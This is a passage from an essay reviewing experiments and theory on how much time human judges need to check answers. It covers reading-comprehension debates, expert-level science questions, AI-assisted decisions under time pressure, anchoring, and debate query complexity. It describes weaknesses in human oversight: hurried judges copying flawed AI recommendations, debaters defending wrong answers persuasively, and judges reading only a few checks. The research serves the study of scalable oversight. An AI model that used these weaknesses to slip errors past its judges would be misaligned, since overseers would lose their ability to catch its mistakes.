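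According to the paper's main text, changing the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and judges were if anything slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The appendix reports a very small increase in accuracy from 60 to 90 seconds. It also reports that the increase with longer limits was largest when judges had only the story, and concludes that accuracy with arguments probably did not depend much on how long judges had to read them.

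Both accounts can be true of the same data if the judges with only the story became slightly more accurate with each increase in time, while the other judges' accuracy stayed flat or fell at 120 seconds. The overall average would then hardly change. But the appendix is the better guide to how unaided judges respond to time, because they are the ones who seem to have benefited.

The pilot's design makes it hard to confirm or rule out small effects. No round included both the 60-second and the 120-second limit, so any comparison between them is also a comparison between rounds, and only 42 of the 55 workers took part in all three rounds. By the third round, the judges had more practice. In the main experiment, accuracy rose by about four points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten, as large as the effects the pilot was meant to detect. The writers were also getting feedback and bonuses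 after each round, and they may have become better at defending wrong answers. Practice would make the longer limits look better than they were, while better deception would make them look worse.

Comparing time limits within a round is fairer, but the samples are small. Each limit in the third round probably covered a few hundred questions. Five answers to one question also provide less information than five answers to different questions, because an unusually hard question makes all five more likely to be wrong. As the previous section explained, a pilot of this size could easily miss a small gain.

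A large gain would have been easier to detect. The invented judge in the previous section improved by 11 points between 60 and 120 seconds, and nothing in the pilot suggests a rise of that size. But in the crude model of the first section, where a person reads from a random starting point, the extra minute adds only about 2.4 points. The pilot's result roughly matches that slow, steady rise. It is evidence against a steep rise that is nearly over after two minutes, but it doesn't show whether accuracy would keep climbing slowly for another 20 minutes.

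### Five minutes per judgment

Parrish and colleagues suspected that single arguments had failed because neither side could point out the flaws in the other's case. They tested this in a second experiment, reported later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten new writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument. Judges answered once after seeing the original arguments and again after seeing the counter-arguments.

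They also recruited the judges more carefully. From 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork, they chose 32, favoring people such as teachers, writers and lawyers. The 32 took part in a pilot to measure how long people need. With no time limit and no access to the story, the judges answered each question from snippets alone or from snippets and arguments, then answered again after the counter-arguments. Finally, they could look at the story for up to five minutes and answer a third time. The 16 judges most accurate on the third answer went on to the main experiment.

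Parrish and colleagues used times from their pilot to set a five-minute limit for each judgment in the main experiment, where judges had the story from the start. The median judge among the 16 in the pilot took 73 seconds over the first answer, 56 seconds over the second and 117 seconds once the story was available. A quarter of the first answers took more than 101 seconds, and a quarter of the answers with the story took more than 195. They based the limit on the sum of those last two figures, 296 seconds.

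The five-minute limit was generous compared with the time judges chose to spend in the pilot. Someone who took the median time for each step would finish in 190 seconds, with nearly two minutes left over. But people may need far more time to be sure than they chose to take, and five minutes of normal reading covers only about a quarter of a story.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. In one round, the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. Judges were overconfident, and some said they disliked looking indecisive, so Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to raise that threshold to 75%. The last column of the table leaves out abstentions.

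| Incentive to abstain | What the judge saw | Judgment | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Story and snippets | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Weak | Story and snippets | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Story, snippets and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Weak | Story, snippets and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
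| Strong | Story and snippets | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Strong | Story and snippets | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Story, snippets and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Strong | Story, snippets and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Arguments again did not help. Under the weak incentive, judges with arguments gave about three more wrong answers per hundred than judges without them, and were more often confidently wrong. Under the strong incentive, the difference in wrong answers disappeared. None of these differences was statistically significant.

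The rows for the second judgment show how the same people did on the same questions with up to five more minutes. Under the weak incentive, the extra time made no difference, and judges without arguments were correct 74.8% of the time in both judgments. This is the closest either study comes to directly measuring the effect of five more minutes, and it favors the view that they add very little.

Several things weaken this evidence. Judges had just committed to an answer, as in the two-response experiments. They received new material along with the extra time, so the result mixes the effects of both. They could also submit their second answer within seconds.

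Under the strong incentive, correct answers rose from the first judgment to the second by 3.4 points without arguments and by 4.1 points with them, while the share of wrong answers did not change. On balance, judges who had abstained used the second period to find the right answer. A design that forced everyone to choose at the first opportunity might hide this gain. However, the statistical tests found no reliable difference between first and second judgments, so the gain could be chance.

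### Why the two studies do not make one curve

In one study, judges with a story and snippets scored about 73% after 90 seconds. In the other, at five minutes, 74.8% answered correctly and 8.0% abstained, which would give a score of about 79% if those who abstained had flipped a coin. A line between these two scores rises by roughly 1.5 percentage points per minute, which could suggest that accuracy is still climbing, but the scores come from different studies.

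The main obstacle to attributing the gap to time is that the two groups had different kinds of judges. The 90-second group consisted of 194 crowd workers who had passed a short reading test. The five-minute group was the better half of 32 people hired for their background in work with texts. Selection alone could account for the difference. If the 32 judges' true accuracy followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of seven points, keeping the better half would raise the group's average by up to 5.6 points, about the size of the whole gap.

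Different incentives also complicate the comparison. The five-minute judges could abstain and lost money for wrong answers, while the crowd workers earned the same 15 cents for a wrong answer as for no answer. The mix of questions may also have differed. The five-minute study didn't test judges with the story alone, because the single-turn study had already shown that snippets help, so there is no unaided score at five minutes. Each main experiment gave all its judges the same time limit, and only the pilot varied it.

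### Are two minutes, or five, simply too short?

The most obvious objection is that the experiments didn't give people enough time for their accuracy to rise. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60. In that case, though, Parrish and colleagues would have expected the effect to differ more from worker to worker.

The original QuALITY data strengthen this reply. In the untimed test by Pang and colleagues, the majority answer of three new readers was right on 89.1% of the hard questions. That is equivalent to about 93% on questions with two options, 14 points above the five-minute judges' adjusted score of 79%. A single reader would do a little worse, and the two sets of questions differ, but the gap is large enough that extra time could still improve accuracy substantially.

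Careful readers also rated how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, 81% of their ratings said that answering required at least a long paragraph or two, and 26% said it required a third of the text or more. A third of a 5,000-word story takes about seven minutes to read at normal speed, so for roughly a quarter of the hard questions, neither 120 seconds nor five minutes would be enough unless the judge skimmed or searched for the right parts. Accuracy on these questions might stay near the level of an informed guess for several minutes and then rise sharply. An experimenter who tested only those first minutes would see a plateau and miss the later rise.

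Other researchers have chosen five minutes because it is short. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which also used QuALITY, told participants that five minutes is usually not enough to read the whole story and that this is intentional. In many later debate experiments, the judge could not see the text at all.

Some hard questions might stay hard no matter how long judges read. Members of the two-turn team read four of the stories and rated the arguments for every question about them. They found that some questions were about plain facts, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. On the interpretive questions, both answers could be defended and one was merely better, so more time would help little. But most hard questions cannot be of this kind, since careful readers agreed with the answer key on the great majority of them.

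With snippets, judges were more accurate than with the story alone and spent less time. This suggests that judges with the story alone had not learned all they could, since a few quotations from the text supplied part of what they were missing. The writers who chose the quotations had read the whole story, but half of them were defending the wrong answer. Even so, the two sets of quotations together helped judges more than the extra time allowed in the pilot. The difficulty in the first two minutes therefore seems to lie in finding the relevant passage, which would explain how extra seconds can add almost nothing even when the deciding evidence is only a few pages further down.

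### When the judge lacks the knowledge

Reading questions are useful for these experiments because almost anyone who reads the whole story can answer them. This is not true of many other questions that people might have to judge. GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with or working toward doctorates and designed so that a web search will not reveal the answer. Skilled people from other fields attempted the questions with full access to the web and large bonuses for correct answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they spent more than 30 minutes on a typical question and scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%.

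The non-experts' 34% on GPQA becomes 56% after conversion to two options. These clever, motivated people, with half an hour and the whole web, did worse than crowd workers did on QuALITY with 90 seconds and a story. The evidence was probably available to the non-experts in some form, but they could not recognize it or put it together in that time. The experts scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they later acknowledged. Some of the remaining disagreements probably come from errors in the questions, which would keep any judge below 100% however long they had.

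By September 2026, the best AI systems scored about 95% on the most carefully filtered GPQA questions, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). Non-experts who checked such a system's answers by searching the web would be far less reliable than the system.

GPQA measures accuracy at only one point in time. A score of 34% after half an hour could mean that people had stopped improving or that they were still improving slowly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions to people without training in the subject, some with web access only and some with AI systems as well. On the tests with written or multiple-choice answers, participants had from an hour and a half to six hours per task. They recorded their current best guess every 30 minutes, so the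 same person's accuracy can be followed over time.

With web access only, scores changed little between checkpoints. On a test of solving virology lab problems, these novices answered 5% of questions correctly after up to an hour and a half, while experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 22%. Both figures are low because an answer counted only if it identified every correct statement on a list, which also makes lucky guesses rare. Most of the novices were paid by the hour with no accuracy bonus, so unlike the crowd workers, they had no financial reason to hurry.

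The novices' notes suggest why the hours helped so little. One participant without AI wrote that the biggest obstacle was that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Someone in that position can read for another hour and be no closer to choosing between the options, so their accuracy levels off while it is still low.

The measurements have limits. The first checkpoint came after half an hour, so the study could not detect earlier improvement. If accuracy rose for 20 minutes and then levelled off, it would look flat from the start. Participants could also stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint. Only ten people took part in these tests, usually two per question.

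Among novices who could also consult AI systems, scores kept rising over the same hours on most of the tests. The extra time helped them, presumably because they could ask for an explanation of what they had not understood, or ask again and compare the answers.

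## The view that AI help can stand in for judging time

An AI can sometimes give a judge in seconds what the judge would otherwise need minutes to work out. If so, AI help should raise accuracy most when time is short, and extra time should improve accuracy less for judges with help than for judges without it. An employer could then cut judges' time and lose little accuracy.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied both time pressure and AI help. In the second of their two experiments, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles.

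### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

Each puzzle listed a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the player had to prescribe one of five medicines. Some rules led straight from symptoms to a medicine, while others required an intermediate step. In one example, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also fitted that alien but accounted for fewer of its symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, so the results are average scores, not strictly shares of correct answers.

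Half of the players saw no clock. The others saw one timer counting down the 20 minutes and another counting down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers. It never cut anyone off, so the experiment measured the time people spent under pressure and did not impose a time budget.

One group of players had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation with a one-line reason before answering. A third saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements. The experimenters set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so a player who copied every recommendation would score 0.70.

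The last column of the table gives the drop in score, in hundredths, for each second that players with a timer saved.

| Help | Score without timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Points lost per second saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 | 0.36 |
| Recommendation first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.09 |
| Recommendation after own answer | 0.79 | 79 | 0.76 | 55 | 0.13 |
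| Mixture | 0.73 | 76 | 0.73 | 54 | 0 |

Players without a timer gained 11 points from seeing the recommendation first, and players with a timer gained 23. People who had this help lost about a quarter as much for each second they saved as people who had no help, as the view predicts.

The comparison depends heavily on the players without AI, and each time condition had only about 23 of them. Their score fell 12 points more than that of players who saw the recommendation first, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about seven points for this difference. If AI help had no effect on the drop, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eleven.

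Unaided players did better with more time even though the screen showed them everything from the start. Extra time can therefore help a judge even without new information, provided the problem takes many steps to work through. The base-rate problems in the two-response experiments took hardly any steps.

### How much of the flatness is copying

Someone who copies every recommendation would score 0.70 in this experiment, however much time they had. Players who saw the recommendation first scored only four points above that with a timer and seven points above it without one, so the AI's accuracy accounts for most of their score in both conditions.

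Players also copied the AI more when they were timed. The AI's advice was inferior or wrong on 40% of puzzles, and over-reliance on those puzzles rose from 0.41 without a timer to 0.59 with one. For every 100 puzzles, timed players followed about 24 flawed recommendations instead of 16, but finished in 68 minutes instead of 127.

The timer did little harm if the aim is to get through many puzzles with a high average score, but a lot if the judge is there to catch the AI's mistakes. That harm barely shows in the average score because the AI was usually right.

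The over-reliance figures probably overstate copying somewhat, because they include players who reached the AI's inferior answer on their own. People make that kind of mistake more often when hurried.

People differed a great deal in how they used the advice. Swaroop and colleagues split the players into a more reliant half and a less reliant half. With a timer, the less reliant half scored significantly better than both the unaided players and the AI alone, while the more reliant half beat only the unaided players. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were defined, since people who reject bad advice tend to score well. But the pattern largely held when they sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. For the more reliant half, the AI seems to have replaced their own judgment as well as the time they would have spent judging.

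Asking players to answer before they saw the recommendation reduced over-reliance under the timer to 0.44 and added 14 seconds per puzzle. The average score hardly changed. Delaying the recommendation seemed to matter more on hard puzzles. Among the more reliant players in the mixture group, scores on hard puzzles under the timer were about 70% when the recommendation came after their own answer and 55% when it came first. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

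The same combination of steadier performance and heavier reliance appeared in a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Time pressure clearly lowered performance without AI, and the drop was less evident with AI. But people also gave the AI's suggestions more weight when they were hurried.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the puzzle experiment, a recommendation saved people some thinking. When the evidence is a long text, help can also save them from searching for the right passage. Two experiments on debate went further and gave the judge no access to the story.

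In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the snippets they quoted. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge received a small penalty for each further round, so a judge who was 90% sure gained from another round only if it would raise their confidence by about two percentage points.

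Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, served as debater and consultant in the same experiment, judges were about as accurate in debates (78%) as in consultancies (80%).

Debates by humans were also shorter, at about 89% of the length of consultancies. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. The paper puts debates at 68% of the length because it compares only rounds, 2.7 against 4.0, but each debate round contained more text, 1,319 characters against 1,004. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a judge needs about 2.5 minutes to read a debate and 2.8 minutes to read a consultancy. Debate therefore added ten points of accuracy and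 saved about 20 seconds of reading.

These estimates cover only reading time. Judges also wrote questions to the debaters, and they had no time limit. Participants could take their turns at any time, so a debate could last for days. In one published transcript, the judge admits to overlooking part of one debater's evidence and is "not sure where I was mentally last week".

Debaters showed judges 3.5% of the story on average, about 160 words, which take 40 seconds to read. The time-limited readers in the original QuALITY data had about as long with a story, since they had 45 seconds to both read and answer. On hard questions like these, they scored the equivalent of at most 60% with two options. The comparison is loose, because the debate judges were different people and also read several hundred words of argument. Still, it suggests that 40 seconds of reading helps much more when someone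 who knows the whole story has picked the passages.

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debates and consultancies had the same word limits, so debate's advantage over consultancy did not come from giving judges more to read.

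The judges in this experiment worked for over a thousand hours and made 6,476 judgments, an average of a little more than nine minutes each. That average covers every arrangement, including judgments made without a transcript, and may include training time. A full-length transcript takes less than four minutes to read, so judges probably spent much of their time rereading, thinking and explaining their answers in writing.

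Judges who read a debate scored 28 points higher than judges with only the question. This gap measures the value of information about the story, not the value of time, because the judges with only the question had nothing to study and more time would hardly have helped them. Dividing the gap by the nine minutes spent on the debate gives about three points per minute, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of extra time. A fair test of whether debate can replace judging time would also include judges who had the story itself for the same nine minutes.

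As a rough benchmark, reading the whole story carefully takes about 21 minutes, and the majority answer of three careful readers reached the equivalent of 93% accuracy on hard questions with two options. Careful readers would probably do better on the questions Khan and colleagues used, which every careful reader had answered correctly. Debate therefore brought judges to within five or ten points of careful readers in less than half the time.

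That advantage shrinks when several questions are about the same story. If each debate takes nine minutes, a judge with three or more questions about one story would finish sooner by reading it at the pace of QuALITY's careful readers. Debate saves the most time when each question needs its own long source, such as when a judge checks one claim in a large archive.

### Would longer debates have raised accuracy?

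Neither experiment was designed to vary judging time, but Khan and colleagues varied the length of debates in one of their preliminary trials, with some arguments of 80 to 110 words and others of 300 to 350. With two debaters and three rounds, the short debates took two to three minutes to read and the long ones seven to nine. Across all the trials with fixed debate transcripts, which differed in length, debater and questions, accuracy ranged only from 86% to 92%, so the extra reading is unlikely to have improved accuracy much.

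In another comparison, judges who could question the debaters after each round had the same accuracy as judges who read a finished transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who expected judges to make better use of a debate if they could ask about whatever puzzled them.

Judges got 12% of debates wrong. In about a quarter of those cases, they had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence, so more time with the same transcript would probably have raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points. In two-thirds of the errors, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and rereading could not have shown judges the passages that the debater left out.

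The New York University judges had more to gain from continuing, because they chose when to stop. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they changed their minds. Requiring one more round in such cases would take little extra time.

Adding judges may improve accuracy more than giving each judge more time. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments of the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six judgments take six times as much human time as one. Some of the gain may have come from judges seeing different debates, since a weak performance by the correct debater in one transcript then matters less. Either way, additional human time was still useful with help from AI debaters.

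### Formats that make an answer easier to check

Presenting the AI's answer more clearly can also help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with no time limit. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it was not.

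One group saw the reasoning as plain text. Another saw it one step at a time, with each quantity in the same color wherever it appeared. A third saw it as simple program code, and the last saw it as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
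| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with the diagram were 12 points more accurate than students with plain text, a statistically significant gain. They also took about seven seconds less, but times varied widely, with standard deviations of about 40 seconds, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the overall result for time is not reliable.

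The share of correct verdicts is also hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The verdicts therefore show how well students spotted errors but give little evidence of how often they would reject correct solutions. Finding the faulty step by guessing is harder, and the diagram's advantage on that task was larger, at 19 points.

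If these gains hold up, they support a modest version of the view. Students judged more accurately in about the same time, roughly a minute, but the study measured accuracy at only one point in time for each format. The formats might have helped students improve faster at first, so that those who spent longer with plain text would eventually catch up. They might also have raised the highest accuracy students could reach with more time.

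Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction does not always save time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction either alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but not their overall accuracy, and the most forcefully persuasive kind made them much slower. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only once the full text was on the screen, so the recorded times leave out any reading people did before then.

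### The theory that a judge need read very little of a debate

Experiments on debate use questions that a person could settle by reading for half an hour. For much harder questions, the best argument that debate saves time is mathematical. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits (0s or 1s) a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest sufficient number the problem's debate query complexity.

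A simple example shows why the number can be small. Suppose the question is whether a list of a million 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Someone working alone has to read the whole list. In a debate, Alice claims that the count of 1s is even and writes down, after each entry, whether the count so far is odd or even. Bob disagrees and points to one entry where he says she went wrong.

The judge reads Bob's line number, which takes 20 bits, enough to number a million lines. The judge then reads the entry on that line and Alice's results before and after it. These three bits show whether the line is correct, and they bring the total the judge reads to 23 bits out of millions. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her lines must contain a mistake, and Bob can point to it. If every line is right, he has nothing to point to and loses.

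Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same trick, which they call cross-examination, works very generally. If a computation has *m* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits. Their main theorem is that the problems a debate can settle with a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve these problems, given enough time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, if it also gets a hint of limited length that is the same for every input of that length. Earlier work had shown that debate can settle these problems, but the judge might have had to do a great deal of work. In the new proof, Alice writes out the judge's work and Bob points to one suspect step.

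They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If every bit of the input can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries, or 20 bits read, for a million-bit input. That is the logarithm of the input's length, *n*, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. If checking the original debate took *n*³ steps, the method would need about 63 bits, which is still a tiny part of the input. Doubling the input's length would add only three more.

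The theorem makes strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the other's mistake. The problem has a definite answer, everyone agrees on the rules for checking a step, and the judge never misreads anything. The debate can be extremely long, because the theorem limits only how much the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether debates between real language models show the same pattern and what happens when debaters have limited computing power.

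### Why counting queries is not counting minutes

Each query in the theorem reads one bit, but a person who checks one step of a real argument has to understand the question, the step and whatever the step relies on. A judge would need 23 seconds to make 23 queries at one second each, and more than 11 minutes at 30 seconds each. The theorem is consistent with both, because it describes how the number of queries grows with the size of the problem, not how long each query takes.

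Human judges also make mistakes, and a method that relies on very few checks has little protection against them. A judge with a 99% chance of reading each of 23 items correctly would have only a 79% chance of getting all 23 right. Repeating the checks would reduce the errors but take more time.

In more recent theory, which includes human judgment in the model, some arguments are more demanding to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's verdict on a simple claim as a black box, so the debaters can ask for the verdict but cannot inspect the reasoning behind it. The paper also drops the assumption that Bob can always find Alice's mistake.

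In one example, a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new debate rules, Alice loses if her argument is this sensitive to small errors.

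Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a number, *ρ*, which is about 4 in the 66-paper case and 50 in the other. Real arguments often have several levels, because whether a paper supports a claim may itself depend on other claims. With *d* levels, one run of the debate, which ends in one human verdict, has at least a 1/*ρ*^*d* chance of catching a false answer. A reliable result therefore takes at least about *ρ*^*d* checks. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

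With *ρ* at 4, an argument with three levels needs about 64 checks and one with five levels needs about 1,000. At 90 seconds per check, a person would need more than an hour and a half for the shorter argument and about 25 hours for the longer one. But the lower limit includes Bob's checks as well as the judge's. If Bob could reliably predict what a person would say about each simple claim, he could do most of the checks and leave only a few to the judge.

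## The view that AI help makes judging time more valuable

A wrong answer from an AI can add to a judge's work, because the judge has to reject it before giving the right one. If rejecting it takes time, hurried judges will repeat the AI's mistakes, and judges with more time will correct some of them. The timed puzzle players copied more flawed recommendations than the untimed players did, which fits this pattern. On this view, AI help makes accuracy rise more steeply with time, at least on questions the AI gets wrong, so an employer who introduces it should be cautious about cutting judges' time.

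### Anchoring as a way of saving effort

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one is shown, here the AI's. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people start from that answer, adjust it using what they know, and stop too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on later work by Lieder and others that treats stopping early as a rational choice to give up some accuracy to save time.

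Suppose an AI puts the share of tumor cells in a tissue image at 40%, and the true share is 20%. A pathologist starts from 40%, and every five seconds of looking halves the remaining error, so the estimate moves to 30%, then 25%, then 22.5%. The gains are 10 points, 5 points and 2.5 points. If another five seconds are worthwhile only when they remove at least four points of error, the pathologist should stop after ten seconds, at 25%. On a busy day, when they must remove at least eight points, the pathologist should stop after five seconds, at 30%. Both estimates are too close to the AI's, and the hurried one is closer. To stop sensibly, the pathologist needs to know only how much another look usually changes an estimate, not the true share.

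Like a judge who reaches a decision boundary early, this pathologist would gain nothing from a longer time limit, only from having less reason to hurry or from a rule requiring more time on each case.

For choices between two answers, Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with odds. An ideal judge multiplies the starting odds by the odds from the evidence and the odds from the AI's answer. An anchored judge raises the AI's part to a power, *β*, greater than 1. Suppose the starting odds that a student will pass are even, the student's record favors failing by three to one, and an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass. The AI's answer favors passing by 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to one, so the odds of failing are 3/2.3, or about 1.3 to one, and the ideal judge says "fail". With *β* = 2, the AI's part grows to about 5.4, which is more than the record's 3, so the anchored judge says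 "pass".

A judge with no anchoring who believed that the AI was right 85% of the time would also say "pass", because the odds that the AI was right would be 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to one. Counting how often people agree with an AI therefore cannot distinguish anchoring from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy.

### Forced waits of 10 to 25 seconds

In an experiment with 47 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time weakens anchoring. The participants used ten facts about each student, such as weekly study hours, absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass a class. They practiced on 15 students and learned the right answer after each one. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true for the practice students, but on other students it was right about two-thirds of the time.

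Participants then judged 36 new students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and each person got the four times in a random order. Nobody could move on before the time ran out. The experimenters flipped a correct prediction for eight of the students, two in each block. An informed person had a fair chance of catching these false predictions.

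People disagreed with the flipped predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with a flipped prediction was right, so accuracy on these students was 19 percentage points higher with the extra 15 seconds. On the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

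The sample was small, with 94 judgments of flipped predictions in each time condition, so the 19-point difference has a standard error of about seven points. A straight line fitted to all four times rises by one point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over 15 seconds, the gain could therefore be anywhere from less than 2 points to 27. All 94 judgments at each time also concerned the same eight students, and a different eight might have led to a different result.

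The experiment also had no group without the AI, which matters more for this view than the sample size does. Ten facts with their labels might run to 40 or 50 words, which take 10 to 12 seconds to read. Some people given 10 seconds may not have finished reading, and they would have done better with 25 seconds whether or not an AI had given them a wrong answer. If unaided accuracy on the same eight students would also have risen by 19 points, the AI lowered accuracy without making the extra time any more valuable.

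The results for the 28 ordinary students suggest a further limit. The AI's predictions were right for 21 of the 36 students (58.3%). Since the eight flipped predictions were wrong, the AI must also have made seven genuine mistakes among the other 28. People disagreed with it on only about three of those 28 students, so they caught fewer than half of the seven mistakes, and extra time did not increase their disagreement. The AI probably made these mistakes on students whose records were misleading, and people saw only the same records.

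Extra time therefore seems to help judges reject a wrong answer when they know enough to see that it is wrong, as Rastogi and colleagues predicted. A flipped prediction makes this easier, since the facts on the screen usually contradict it. In a second experiment, with 479 people, more time without an explanation was not enough to move people away from the AI's wrong predictions.

The task was also simple, with everything the participants needed on one screen, and even the longest time was under half a minute. The result cannot show whether a judge checking a long answer against a long source would keep getting more accurate over several minutes.

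In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did half of the images in each round under time constraints, and they gave the AI more weight when hurried. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports how far such estimates moved toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its figure). The average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. That analysis covers 560 estimates, which is the number 28 people would produce for 20 images, so the two papers probably describe the same people and are not independent evidence.

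Giving an AI's estimate about half the weight is not necessarily a mistake. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, moving halfway toward independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and people typically move only about 30% of the way. In about 7% of assessments, however, the experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's incorrect one. They did this no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

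### Time before and after the AI's answer appears

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants followed the AI's suggestions more often when they had more time to make a final decision, which looks like the opposite effect.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, people did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated counts. They answered each problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time before the first answer separately from the time after the suggestion appeared. Giving people less time before the first answer increased their reliance on the AI in some tasks but not others. Giving them less time to revise usually reduced it, according to a summary by Swaroop and colleagues.

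The order in which people saw the AI's answer and formed their own may explain the difference. The students' judges saw the AI's answer at the start, so it could serve as their anchor. Cao and colleagues' participants had already formed their own answer, and they generally kept to it. If people need time to move away from their starting point, extra time will move them away from the AI's answer in the first design and toward it in the second. This is an inference, because neither experiment compared the two orders.

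A more mundane explanation is that revising an answer takes time, because the person has to read the suggestion, compare it with the problem and enter a change. Someone who runs out of time keeps their first answer, which lowers reliance even if they found the suggestion convincing.

The two experiments also differ in what they measured. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often participants disagreed with flipped predictions, where disagreeing was correct by design. Cao and colleagues measured how often people followed suggestions, which improves accuracy only if the suggestions are better than the answers they replace. Cao and colleagues' result is good evidence that people need time to take in advice, but not much evidence on whether they need time to resist bad advice.

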